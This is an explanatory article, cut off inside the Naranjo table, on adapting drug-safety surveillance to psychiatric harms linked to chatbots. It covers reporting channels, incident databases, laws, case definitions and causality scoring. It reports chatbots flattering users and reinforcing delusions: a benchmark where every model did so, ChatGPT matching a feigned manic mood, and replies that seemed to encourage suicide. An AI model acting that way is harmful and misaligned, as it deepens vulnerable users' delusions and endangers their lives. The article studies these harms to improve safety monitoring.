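# Detecting rare psychological harms of chatbots with drug-safety surveillance methods

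## How drug-safety surveillance works and why it is proposed for chatbots

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, specialists search the reports for unusual patterns, and regulators decide whether to issue a warning or to restrict or withdraw the medicine. By 2026 psychiatrists and AI researchers were proposing similar monitoring for chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. They were concerned about users who become delusional, manic, suicidal or dependent during heavy use. Nobody had established whether chatbots contribute to such crises, or how often.

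### Why testing before release misses rare harms

A clinical trial may enrol a few thousand people, while a successful drug reaches millions, so a side effect that affects one user in ten thousand may never appear in the trial. Under the rule of three, if none of n people has an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for n above 30, at a time when surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths.

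If each of n people independently has a risk p of harm, the chance that none is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 2.996/n (the numerator is −ln 0.05), or about 3/n. With no cases among 3,000 people, then, the true rate may still be about 1 in 1,000. This figure is an upper limit, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, which traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, warns that estimates become increasingly pessimistic when decision makers combine several such limits.

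Chatbots widen the gap because so many people use them. Suppose, to invent a figure, that chatbot use triggered psychosis in one user in 100,000. A trial of 3,000 people would have a 97% chance of finding no cases. Yet OpenAI counted 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025, and at that rate 8,000 of them would fall ill. A trial would need about 300,000 participants to have a 95% chance of finding even one case, and that case would prove little, since some people in any group of that size develop psychosis anyway.

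Much chatbot testing examines outputs and involves no patients. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that runs models through simulated conversations resembling cases in the press. Every model reinforced the simulated user's delusions to some degree, and on average the models offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. Such a test can expose a hazard but not measure how many users fall ill. Trials of chatbots built for mental health do enrol people, but *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of the research, found only two studies with a formal process for monitoring adverse events and none that defined the term.

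### From thalidomide to organised reporting

Doctors pooled reports of suspected drug harms long before the term "pharmacovigilance" existed. After a girl died under chloroform in 1848 and further deaths followed, *The Lancet* set up a commission that asked doctors in Britain and its colonies to report deaths under anaesthesia. Permanent reporting systems came only after thalidomide, which companies sold in more than fifty countries from the late 1950s as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* estimates that the drug harmed about 12,000 infants, 40% of whom died. Many had phocomelia, a rare malformation of the limbs. The United States largely avoided the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, withheld approval for lack of safety data.

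Individual doctors raised the alarm about thalidomide. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that malformations, which ordinarily affect about 1.5% of babies, had reached nearly 20% among babies whose mothers took the drug. Widukind Lenz voiced the same suspicion at a paediatric meeting in Germany. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) points out that McBride's letter already contained what a spontaneous report (an unsolicited report of a suspected harm) needs. McBride also had three advantages that people studying chatbots lack: phocomelia was otherwise very rare, the excess of malformations was about thirteenfold, and pregnancy confined the exposure to a few months. Psychosis, mania and suicidality are far more common and have many other causes, so a handful of cases stands out much less.

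Governments then set up permanent systems for reporting suspected drug reactions. Britain introduced its reporting form, the Yellow Card, in 1964 or 1965 (accounts differ). In 1968, ten countries began to pool their reports through the World Health Organization, and by 2019 the programme had 165 member countries, according to *WHODrug*.

This kind of surveillance starts when someone connects a drug with a harm and reports it. Analysts search the pooled reports for a signal, which is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm strongly enough to justify investigation, but does not prove it. One common test, disproportionality analysis, checks whether a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products'. Reviewers then read the individual cases and weigh the timing, the patient's other illnesses and other possible causes. To confirm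 the signal, researchers need studies with a comparison group and a known number of users. Regulators can then act, and *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* lists the usual measures in Britain: new wording on the label, narrower permitted uses, a move from open sale to prescription, and published safety warnings.

Acting directly on reports would be risky, because the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of harms. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* gives an estimate that only 10% of serious drug reactions in Britain, and 2–4% of non-serious ones, are reported to the regulator.

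Drug-safety specialists distinguish adverse events from adverse reactions. An adverse event is a harmful occurrence during or after exposure to a product, whether or not the product caused it. An adverse reaction is a response to the product. If a man starts using a chatbot every night in March and is admitted to hospital with psychosis in April, he has had an adverse event, but calling it an adverse reaction requires a judgement that the chatbot contributed. European rules that took effect in 2012 define an adverse reaction broadly, as any "noxious and unintended" response to a medicine, including one that follows misuse. A similarly broad definition would matter for chatbots, since many people use general-purpose ones for therapy.

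### The suspected harms and Østergaard's hypothesis

The published cases mainly involve delusions, fixed beliefs that persist despite clear evidence against them. Au Yeung and colleagues describe three recurring themes: a spiritual awakening or hidden truth, a conscious or godlike AI, and a romance that the user believes is mutual. Hallucinations and disordered thinking, also features of psychosis, rarely appear. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes an Ontario man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis who opened ChatGPT to help with his son's school assignment. Over three weeks he became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula, and he lost sleep and appetite.

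Other reports describe mania (abnormally raised mood and energy with little need for sleep) and suicides or suicide attempts after a chatbot's replies seemed to encourage them. Dependence is harder to define. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* treats it as a possible behavioural addiction that could raise the risk of psychosis, while *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes compulsive use, broken sleep and withdrawal from other people even when no single message in a conversation looks unsafe.

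In a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, before anyone had verified a case, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard hypothesised that chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis*, he reasoned that the conflict between a chatbot seeming alive and the user knowing it is a machine could feed a delusion, especially when the replies confirm far-fetched ideas. His examples were hypothetical, including a patient who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot.

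Østergaard later focused mainly on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them. Developers reinforce it when they tune a model on people's ratings of its answers, because raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs. *Chatbots and delusions* (Østergaard, 2025) extended the hypothesis to mania and proposed four ways chatbots could contribute: praise that lifts an already elated mood, instant replies that keep pace with racing thoughts, encouragement of sexual impulses, and lost sleep. To test this, Østergaard wrote to ChatGPT as though he were at least mildly manic. The replies matched the mood he feigned and helped him pitch a cryptocurrency tied to the movements of the planets. He conceded that this was one conversation and that he might have steered the chatbot. The test shows that ChatGPT can produce such replies, but not how they affect patients.

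### The dispute over "AI psychosis" and the proposal for digital adverse events

In 2025 the press settled on the name "AI psychosis", and psychiatrists have argued about it since. One objection is that the name implies a cause that nobody has demonstrated. It also fits the cases badly, since most involve delusions without the other features of psychosis, and some involve mania or emotional dependence without psychosis. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, prefer "AI-associated delusions". Others would keep a recognised label, arguing that it prompts clinicians to ask about chatbots and gives researchers something to define and count.

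In *Chatbot psychosis*, Kumari and Otermans (2026) call the phenomenon "no longer just a hypothesis", although they acknowledge that no epidemiological studies exist. Their evidence is media reports and personal accounts, which can make a hypothesis worth testing but cannot confirm it. Au Yeung and colleagues use "AI-associated psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. This term suits surveillance better because it assumes nothing about cause. They add that a well-known label can change what researchers are trying to count, because people start to interpret their own experiences through a term they met online.

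The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* proposes replacing the label with a neutral category borrowed from drug safety. It defines a digital adverse event as an unintended negative outcome, whether cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational or psychiatric, that is linked in time to the use of a digital system, especially a conversational one. It classifies each event by type of symptom, presumed mechanism, severity, user vulnerability and system features. It calls the systematic search for such events "digital psychopathovigilance".

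The category is appealing because a doctor or relative can record an event without first deciding what caused it. But the "presumed mechanism" axis encourages guessing at the cause, and record-keepers would have to keep that guess separate from the decision to count the case. The category also ranges from psychosis to "epistemic overreliance" (roughly, trusting the chatbot too much), which has no agreed clinical threshold.

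Au Yeung and colleagues note that clinicians see patients but not the workings of the model, developers hold the conversation logs but lack clinical training, and regulators have powers but no safety signals to act on. They propose a loop based on pharmacovigilance, in which clinicians detect cases, reporting channels collect them, researchers and developers look for the mechanism and fix the model, and regulators check that the fix was made. They suggest that Britain's Yellow Card scheme could take reports about chatbots. A year earlier, Psychiatric Times (2025) had surveyed the known harms and found no systematic monitoring.

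### How a chatbot differs from a drug

Unlike a tablet of a given name and strength, which contains the same substance from month to month, a chatbot can change overnight and keep its name. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after finding it too sycophantic. A report that names only "ChatGPT" may therefore concern any of several products. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), an analysis of 185 reports, found that the harms clustered in the second and third quarters of 2025, and it calls for surveillance that follows model releases. The dates alone cannot show whether the cluster reflects a change in the product or the first prominent press stories, which appeared in May and June of that year.

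Drug assessors like to ask whether more of a product brings more harm. Chatbots also don't come in doses, so investigators must first decide what to measure. They could count hours, messages or nights without sleep, or rate the emotional intensity of the exchange, and these measures may not agree. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises press cases in which harm followed anywhere from less than 48 hours to months of use. Augustin and colleagues mention a man with no previous mental illness who spent over 300 hours in conversation.

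The exposure also varies from user to user, because a chatbot adapts its text to what each person has written, whereas patients on the same tablet all swallow the same compound. Augustin and colleagues propose an "amplification spiral" in which the output mirrors the user's language, builds on the user's private ideas and endorses them without checking them against reality. In one case they cite, a man asked ChatGPT to search a restaurant receipt for hidden messages, and it replied with supposed references to his mother and to intelligence agencies. A user who did not suspect hidden messages would not have received that reply. Augustin and colleagues stress that the spiral is still a hypothesis.

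The hardest problem is reverse causation, in which the illness may drive the chatbot use. A person becoming manic sleeps less, talks more and has more ideas, and a chatbot is available at any hour, so heavy use may be an early symptom. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider this plausible, along with a two-way path in which illness leads to heavy use that makes the illness worse. Buck and Maheux, in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, found that young adults at elevated risk of psychosis were more likely to use chatbots for emotional support and much more likely to report delusion-like experiences. Because they surveyed people at a single point in time, their data are consistent with either direction of causation. Drug researchers face a similar problem when patients take a painkiller for the first pains of an undiagnosed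 disease, which can then look like an effect of the painkiller. The problem is harder to avoid with chatbots because users set their own exposure hour by hour, without a prescription.

### Publicity, self-selection and clinicians' expectations

Most reports about chatbots come through the press, support groups and clinicians who already suspect a link, and each of these sources can bias the evidence. Publicity can produce stimulated reporting, a rise in reports without a rise in harm, and it favours the most severe cases. A psychiatrist at the Université de Montréal, writing in Stuff, describes an analysis of 71 news articles on 36 mental health crises. Suicide accounted for more than half of the cases with a clearly described severity, and only one case had formal clinical or police records. The psychiatrist compares the situation with thalidomide, where early reports also came before epidemiological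 evidence. That precedent is a reason to investigate, but early reports can also raise alarms that later studies find unfounded.

Self-selection is a different source of bias. People who join a support group or answer an appeal for stories have usually already concluded that a chatbot harmed them, while those who use one for hours a day without trouble have no reason to write in. The content of the 185 reports also varied with who wrote them. Relatives and other observers mentioned loss of insight, and most kinds of delusional belief, more often than the affected people did. This may be partly because a person in the middle of a delusion does not recognise it as one.

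Finally, clinicians tend to find what they look for. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard called himself "quite certain that there is a causal relationship", but added that his personal opinion was uninteresting and the hypothesis needed testing. A doctor who is that certain will ask about chatbots more often and record more cases, a form of ascertainment bias. In a hypothetical population, 40% of young adults use a chatbot every week and chatbots have no effect on psychosis. A clinic that questioned all of its 100 new patients would find about 40 users, the same share as among young adults in general. If it questioned only the 20 patients whose delusions involve computers, it might find 18 users, and a paper on those 18 would look like strong evidence of harm.

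## Collecting reports and deciding what counts as a case

A British doctor who suspects a drug reaction can fill in a Yellow Card to report it. Reiter noted in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* in April 2026 that no government rule on chatbots matched the duty to report harm from medicines and devices. A suspected chatbot harm may instead be reported to a journalist, a volunteer database, a lawyer or the company's support desk, or it may go unreported. Anyone who wants to count cases has to combine reports from these sources, none of which was set up to track illness.

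### Incident databases

Two public databases collect reports of harm from all kinds of AI. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mostly submit news articles they happen to have read, and its editors group articles about the same event under one entry. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the other database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news platform. In 2026 it held 9,218 incidents, compared with 1,460 in the AI Incident Database.

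Some of the OECD entries are duplicates. The monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may count an article published a week after the first reports as a new incident. News coverage of a suicide can last months, from the death to the lawsuit to the company's reply. The monitor also includes composite narratives, meaning trend pieces and general warnings that describe no particular person.

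Mengesha and colleagues tried to use both databases to count conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged the harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025, they found 77 matching entries in the OECD monitor. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, three individual cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm remained, with a harm count of four. The eight matching entries for 2024 were reduced to one case. An analyst using the raw entries would have reported a nearly tenfold rise in a year, but a change from one case to three is too small to support any trend.

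The volunteer database produced 12 matches for 2025. Six concerned individuals, and three described safety tests in which testers drew harmful replies from a chatbot and no patient was involved. The last three were composites, which made the total unreliable. The automated tool that added up the harms gave a total between 10,014 and 110,025, almost all of it from two entries.

In the AI Incident Database, a single composite entry, *Incident 1253*, covers OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence. The entry's incident date is 27 October 2025, the day OpenAI published the estimate. The death of a 16-year-old who allegedly received advice on suicide methods from ChatGPT also has one entry, with eight reports attached. Counts of entries, reports and people therefore differ greatly.

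Both databases also miss cases. Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with AI, record it and pass the record to someone who will publicise it, and then the database has to pick up the story and classify it as relevant. If half of the remaining cases were lost at each of these six steps (an invented figure), one case in 64 would appear in the database. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to be most likely to capture sudden, dramatic harms to articulate English speakers. Dependence that develops gradually over a year would probably never be recorded there.

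They treat the database count as a lower limit on harm and estimate the amount of chatbot use separately. For psychiatric harms, even this lower limit needs careful interpretation. The volunteer database accepts any "alleged" harm, so the count can be a minimum for reported events and still exceed the number of events to which a chatbot contributed.

### What news stories contain

For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, the analysis of 36 crises mentioned in the previous section, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) examined news reports directly instead of using the databases. They searched Google News from a private browser window, pairing words for chatbots with words such as "psychosis", "suicide" and "hospitalization", and screened the first 100 results of each search. Of 214 articles, they kept the 71 that came from a recognised outlet,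 were in English or French, and described a specific case in which a psychiatric crisis followed or accompanied chatbot use. Two coders read each article, filled in a standard template and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers did not check the stories against medical or court records because they were studying the reporting itself.

The search went back to November 2022, but every article that qualified appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, so the sample lacks the first prominent stories of May and June 2025. This may be because the search engine favours recent news. The publication dates do not show when people fell ill.

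Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 described a suicide and 12 a psychiatric admission. ChatGPT appeared in 51 of the 71 articles and Character.AI, a service offering chatbot personas, in ten. The evidence was thin, with 34 articles relying mainly on chat logs or screenshots and eight on family testimony. In 38 articles the coders could not tell whether the person had a psychiatric history, and only four articles gave an alternative explanation for the crisis.

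The review's abstract gives these percentages as shares of "cases", but its tables count articles, so a death covered by six newspapers counts six times. If, hypothetically, two suicides were covered by six articles each and eight other crises by one article each, suicides would make up 12 of the 20 articles (60%) but only 2 of the 10 cases (20%). The review's 57% share for suicide could be distorted in the same way. Similarly, all ten articles on Character.AI concerned minors, but they may describe very few children.

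### Lawsuits, complaints and device reports

Lawsuits are closely tied to the news. Of the 45 articles for which Chung and colleagues could code legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, and they suggest that litigation gives journalists a ready-made story with named parties and documents. An analyst who adds court cases to news stories will mostly be adding the same people again. Lawsuits are still useful for surveillance because they may bring out dated transcripts that the family or the company would otherwise keep private. But a legal complaint is one side's argument, and lawsuits over-represent deaths compared with recoveries, as well as families who can find a lawyer.

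Users can complain to the company, which is best placed to know which model they were using and what it wrote, but Reiter points out that vendors treat such feedback as sensitive commercial data. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which had to recruit its own cases through channels with limited reach, recommends that companies share anonymised adverse-event data with independent researchers and health authorities. It recommends including borderline events, such as worrying patterns of use that led to no reported harm. These would be particularly useful because news stories and lawsuits cover disasters almost exclusively.

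Medical-device reporting is the most developed channel but covers the fewest chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues found that as of May 2026 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration had approved no AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder. American regulators can therefore learn little from device reports about the products people use.

### Who has a duty to report

As of late 2026, no British, Californian or New York law clearly requires a company to report that an adult became psychotic while using a general-purpose chatbot. European Union law might require this in some cases.

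In Britain, a chatbot's maker must report serious incidents only if the software counts as a medical device. Rules in force since 16 June 2025 strengthen the monitoring that device makers must carry out after sale. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates both drugs and devices, then explained how these rules apply to mental health software. Its *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) includes among its examples of serious incidents a therapy chatbot that enables suicidal thoughts or delusions. A company that offers a general-purpose assistant and makes no medical claims for it would normally have no duty to report, even if thousands of people use the assistant as a therapist. Reporting is weak in this field anyway. The MHRA cites a study in which only 26% of trials of digital mental health products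 reported adverse events in their main publication.

The EU AI Act goes further. As Mengesha and colleagues described it in May 2026, Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. This can apply to the models behind the biggest chatbots. Article 73 requires reports to national authorities about "high-risk" systems. It is less clear whether a user's delusional episode would count as a serious incident, because the legal definition leaves out many harms that Mengesha and colleagues consider serious by common-sense standards. No EU body has a mandate to combine or publish the reports. Article 72 also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor their products after release, but it doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

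The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which is aimed at catastrophes, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries caused by tampering with a model or losing control of it, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people, or a billion dollars of property, in a single incident of a listed type such as a cyberattack, so sixty unconnected suicides would not qualify.

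California's reporting portal is open to confidential reports from the public and developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Under the law, officials can decide whether to review the public's reports, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The first yearly report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect the same month. Mengesha and colleagues describe it as similarly narrow, since it applies to a handful of developers and to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control.

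A second Californian law deals with suicide directly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates "companion chatbots", but it is not certain that these include ChatGPT. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature contrasted companion products such as Replika with "general-use models such as ChatGPT", while CalMatters (2025) reported that the law would apply to ChatGPT. The enacted definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, and exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. That wording could well cover a general-purpose chatbot with a memory.

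Even if the law covered a chatbot, it would not produce case reports. From 1 July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service and what protocols they follow, without including any information that identifies users. One person in distress might trigger 30 referrals, and a more sensitive detector would raise the total even if users' health had not changed. The reporting requirements do not cover psychosis or mania.

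In September 2026 California enacted a law on children's use of companion chatbots. It includes time limits for minors, mandatory safety plans and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). An analysis for the California Legislature, written while the bill was under consideration, described a version in which the Attorney General would also set up a public mechanism for complaints about companion chatbots. This would give families an official place to report harms, but a mechanism designed around child safety would probably attract few reports about adults.

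### What a usable report contains

Drug regulators generally accept a report as valid if it has four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and an adverse event. A report with only these elements can be registered as a case but has far too little information for anyone to assess it. California's form for critical safety incidents requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of the model, but a psychiatric report needs different information.

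| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Product and model version | App, model name, dates of use, whether memory or voice was on | Links the case to a particular release |
| Onset | Date of the first symptom and, separately, the date heavy use began | Shows which came first |
| Amount of use | Hours a day, longest session, use at night, purpose | Allows comparison between light and heavy users |
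| Earlier illness | Past episodes, diagnoses, family history | Separates a relapse from a first episode |
| Sleep | Usual hours, and hours in the weeks before onset | Sleep loss can bring on mania or be an early symptom of it |
| Drugs and medicines | Cannabis, stimulants, alcohol, medicines started or stopped, with dates | May explain the episode without the chatbot |
| Reporter | Relation to the patient, and what prompted the report | Helps to find duplicates and the effects of publicity |
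| Chat log, if available | Full export with dates, including the user's own messages | Shows who introduced an idea |

The onset date is the most important field for assessing reverse causation, but it is often blank. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, which analysed reports gathered by a support group, had a month and year of onset for only 86 of its 185 cases.

Hours of use are easy to ask about, but a clinician would want to know much more. Olisaeloka and colleagues advise asking what the person used the chatbot for, how much they trusted it and thought of it as human, and whether use clustered around insomnia, intoxication or acute stress. Several of these are themselves risk factors for psychosis. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* lists cannabis and other drugs, disrupted sleep, social isolation, childhood trauma and inherited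 risk. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. Without the drug history, the case would have looked like strong evidence that the chatbot caused the psychosis.

A form should also distinguish "no" from "unknown". In the media review, eight articles stated that the person had no psychiatric history, while 38 gave no usable information. Anyone who merged the two groups would conclude that most of these people had no such history. A relative or lawyer who supplies six screenshots of a chat has chosen them, perhaps from thousands of messages. The full export is better evidence, but it may contain very private messages, so requiring it would deter many people from reporting.

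### Writing a case definition

Investigators must then decide which reports describe the event under study. Au Yeung and colleagues call for criteria based on a consensus of clinicians, and stress that their own summary of recurring patterns is not a set of diagnostic criteria. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that existing definitions are too loose, because "AI psychosis" can refer to anything from contact with angelic beings to falling in love with a chatbot, and one published definition would include any worsening of psychiatric symptoms. That definition would count a person with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps less after using a chatbot, although worry and poor sleep alone are not psychosis.

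Vaccine safety offers a model. The Brighton Collaboration, an international network, writes definitions that grade each report by how well the evidence establishes that the event occurred. A definition for delusions associated with chatbots could follow the same pattern. It might require a false belief that the person held for at least a week despite clear contrary evidence, and that began or worsened within 30 days of chatbot use. (The thresholds are invented, and clinicians would have to agree on real ones.) It could then set these levels:

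- Level 1: a psychiatrist found delusions in a structured assessment, and account records or a full chat log confirm the dates of use.
- Level 2: a clinician recorded delusions without a structured assessment, and the patient or a relative supplied the dates of use.
- Level 3: no clinical record is available, but a first-hand or family account describes the belief, its persistence and the approximate dates.
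- Insufficient information: the account may describe a delusion but lacks a detail that the definition requires.
- Not a case: the person dropped the belief when shown it was wrong, or the symptoms were of another kind, such as anxiety alone.

The levels don't indicate cause, so a case at any level may or may not have been caused by the chatbot. If assessors let their opinion of the cause affect the level, they will use the same suspicion twice, first to decide whether a report counts as a case and again to decide whether the chatbot caused it.

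Most published cases would be classified at Level 3 or below. Augustin and colleagues observe that few include a structured psychiatric assessment or any follow-up, so it is often impossible to tell a first psychotic episode from a flare-up of an undiagnosed condition or from beliefs too mild for a diagnosis. A register should have a separate field for this distinction and allow "unclear" as an answer.

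A stricter case definition excludes more false cases but also loses real ones, so it makes sense to run each analysis twice, once on all the cases and once on only the best-documented. Suppose a register holds 10 cases at Level 1, 30 at Level 2 and 100 at Level 3 (invented numbers). If an apparent link to one model shows up among all 140 cases but disappears among the 40 at Levels 1 and 2, the analyst should suspect the quality of the reports, though 40 cases may also be too few to show a real link. The team should fix the definition before reading the reports, so that they aren't tempted to adjust it to fit a striking case.

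### Coding symptoms and removing duplicates

Reporters describe the same symptom in many ways. One mother writes that her son "thought he was the messiah", another that hers "had been chosen to save physics". Drug regulators code such phrases using the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), a standard vocabulary arranged in five levels. A coder could assign both phrases the term "Delusion of grandeur", which belongs to a series of broader groups, the broadest being psychiatric disorders. Coders should also keep the original words so that others can check the coding.

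The level at which reports are grouped affects the later statistics. If twelve reports are split evenly across four narrow terms, each term has only three, which may be too few for any test to detect a signal. Combining them might make the signal detectable, but a very broad group would mix delusions with insomnia and low mood. MedDRA also has standard groupings of related terms, including one for psychosis and one for suicide and self-injury. Using these leaves researchers less freedom to choose whichever grouping gives the most dramatic result.

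Chatbot cases need some extra rules. Au Yeung and colleagues compared reported cases with the symptoms of psychosis in the two main diagnostic manuals and found several poor fits. Some users attribute a voice or an intention to text on a screen, which a hasty coder might record as a hallucination. Others withdraw from people while becoming intensely sociable with the chatbot. This resembles the social withdrawal of schizophrenia, but these users seem to have redirected their sociability rather than lost it. Products also need coding, and chatbots would need an equivalent of the WHODrug dictionary for medicines, with a separate entry for each model release.

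A register may receive six reports about the same patient, from a mother, a psychiatrist, a lawyer and three newspapers. The safest procedure is to keep all six and link them under one case number, as Chung and colleagues did with their articles, because each may contain a detail the others lack. Reports are harder to link when they don't name the patient. The centre in Uppsala that manages the World Health Organization's drug reports scores pairs of reports by how much they have in common, giving more weight to matches that would rarely occur by chance.

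Suppose a register holds 1,000 reports, which form 499,500 possible pairs, and 100 of those pairs are duplicates. Before any comparison, the odds that a given pair is a duplicate are about 1 to 5,000. Now suppose two reports agree on sex, product and exact date of onset.

- Sex agrees in 98% of true duplicates and 50% of unrelated pairs, a ratio of about 2.
- Product agrees in 90% of true duplicates and 70% of unrelated pairs, because most reports name ChatGPT. The ratio is about 1.3.
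- Date of onset agrees in 70% of true duplicates and one in 365 unrelated pairs, a ratio of about 256.

If the fields are independent, the ratios multiply to about 640, and the odds rise to roughly 640 to 5,000. The chance that the two reports concern one person is still only about 11%. If the home town also matches, and this happens in 80% of true duplicates and 1% of unrelated pairs, the chance rises to about 91%. The details left out to protect privacy are often the ones that reveal duplicates, so a register that removes them too early will count some people several times. Merging reports too readily can instead undercount cases, since two young men who became convinced of similar discoveries in the same month may be two cases.

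### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Definitions and codes are useful only if different people apply them in the same way. The usual check is to have two reviewers classify the same reports without consulting each other and then calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of reports on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall proportion of "case" verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers classify 100 reports as follows (invented numbers):

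| | Reviewer B: case | Reviewer B: not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: case | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Reviewer A: not a case | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 20 + 65 of the 100 reports, so pₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would say "case" for 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the reports and "not a case" for 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so pₑ is 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, though the cut-offs are arbitrary. The 15 disagreements are more informative than this label because they show which words in the definition the reviewers read differently.

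When cases are rare, reviewers can have high raw agreement even if they often disagree about which reports are cases. If two reviewers agreed on two cases and 90 non-cases, and each found four further cases that the other rejected, they would agree on 92% of reports, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.29. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, raters sorted patient records into three categories with 86.1% raw agreement. That figure would correspond to a kappa of about 0.79 if the records were spread evenly over the categories, but about 0.59 if 80% fell into one category and 10% into each of the others.

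Reviewers with a high kappa agree with each other but may still be wrong. Two psychiatrists who both believe that chatbots cause psychosis could agree on nearly every report and be biased in the same way. One precaution is to remove mentions of the chatbot from the reports given to the reviewers who grade symptoms. This works for a clinical note about sleeplessness and grand plans, but it is much harder when the delusion is about the chatbot itself.

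## Judging whether a chatbot contributed to a single case

Once a report meets the case definition, assessors must judge whether the chatbot contributed to the illness. Drug regulators make this kind of judgement about products through causality assessment, a structured method for judging how likely it is that a product contributed to one person's adverse event. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the product, so assessors look at the order of events, other possible causes, and what happens to the symptoms when exposure stops (dechallenge) and when it starts again (rechallenge).

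Au Yeung and colleagues note that existing diagnoses may already allow for chatbot use as a factor that precipitates or perpetuates an episode. A chatbot that had no part in starting a manic episode could still prolong it if its replies discouraged the patient from getting treatment. Assessors should therefore judge onset, worsening and delayed treatment separately.

### The Naranjo questionnaire

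Doctors used to sort suspected drug reactions into "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful" using short definitions, and they often disagreed. *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) broke the judgement into ten questions. Assessors answer "yes", "no" or "do not know" to each, then add up the points. "Do not know" always scores 0. A total of 9 or more is definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. The last column below adapts the questions to chatbots.

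| Question | Yes | No | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Published cases exist, but they are not conclusive |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Compare the first symptom with the start of heavy use |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | Hard to credit if treatment or sleep changed too |
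| 4. Did it reappear when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Depends on the patient choosing to return |
| 5. Could other causes have produced the reaction on their own? | −1 | +2 | Sleep loss, drugs, medicines, mood disorder |
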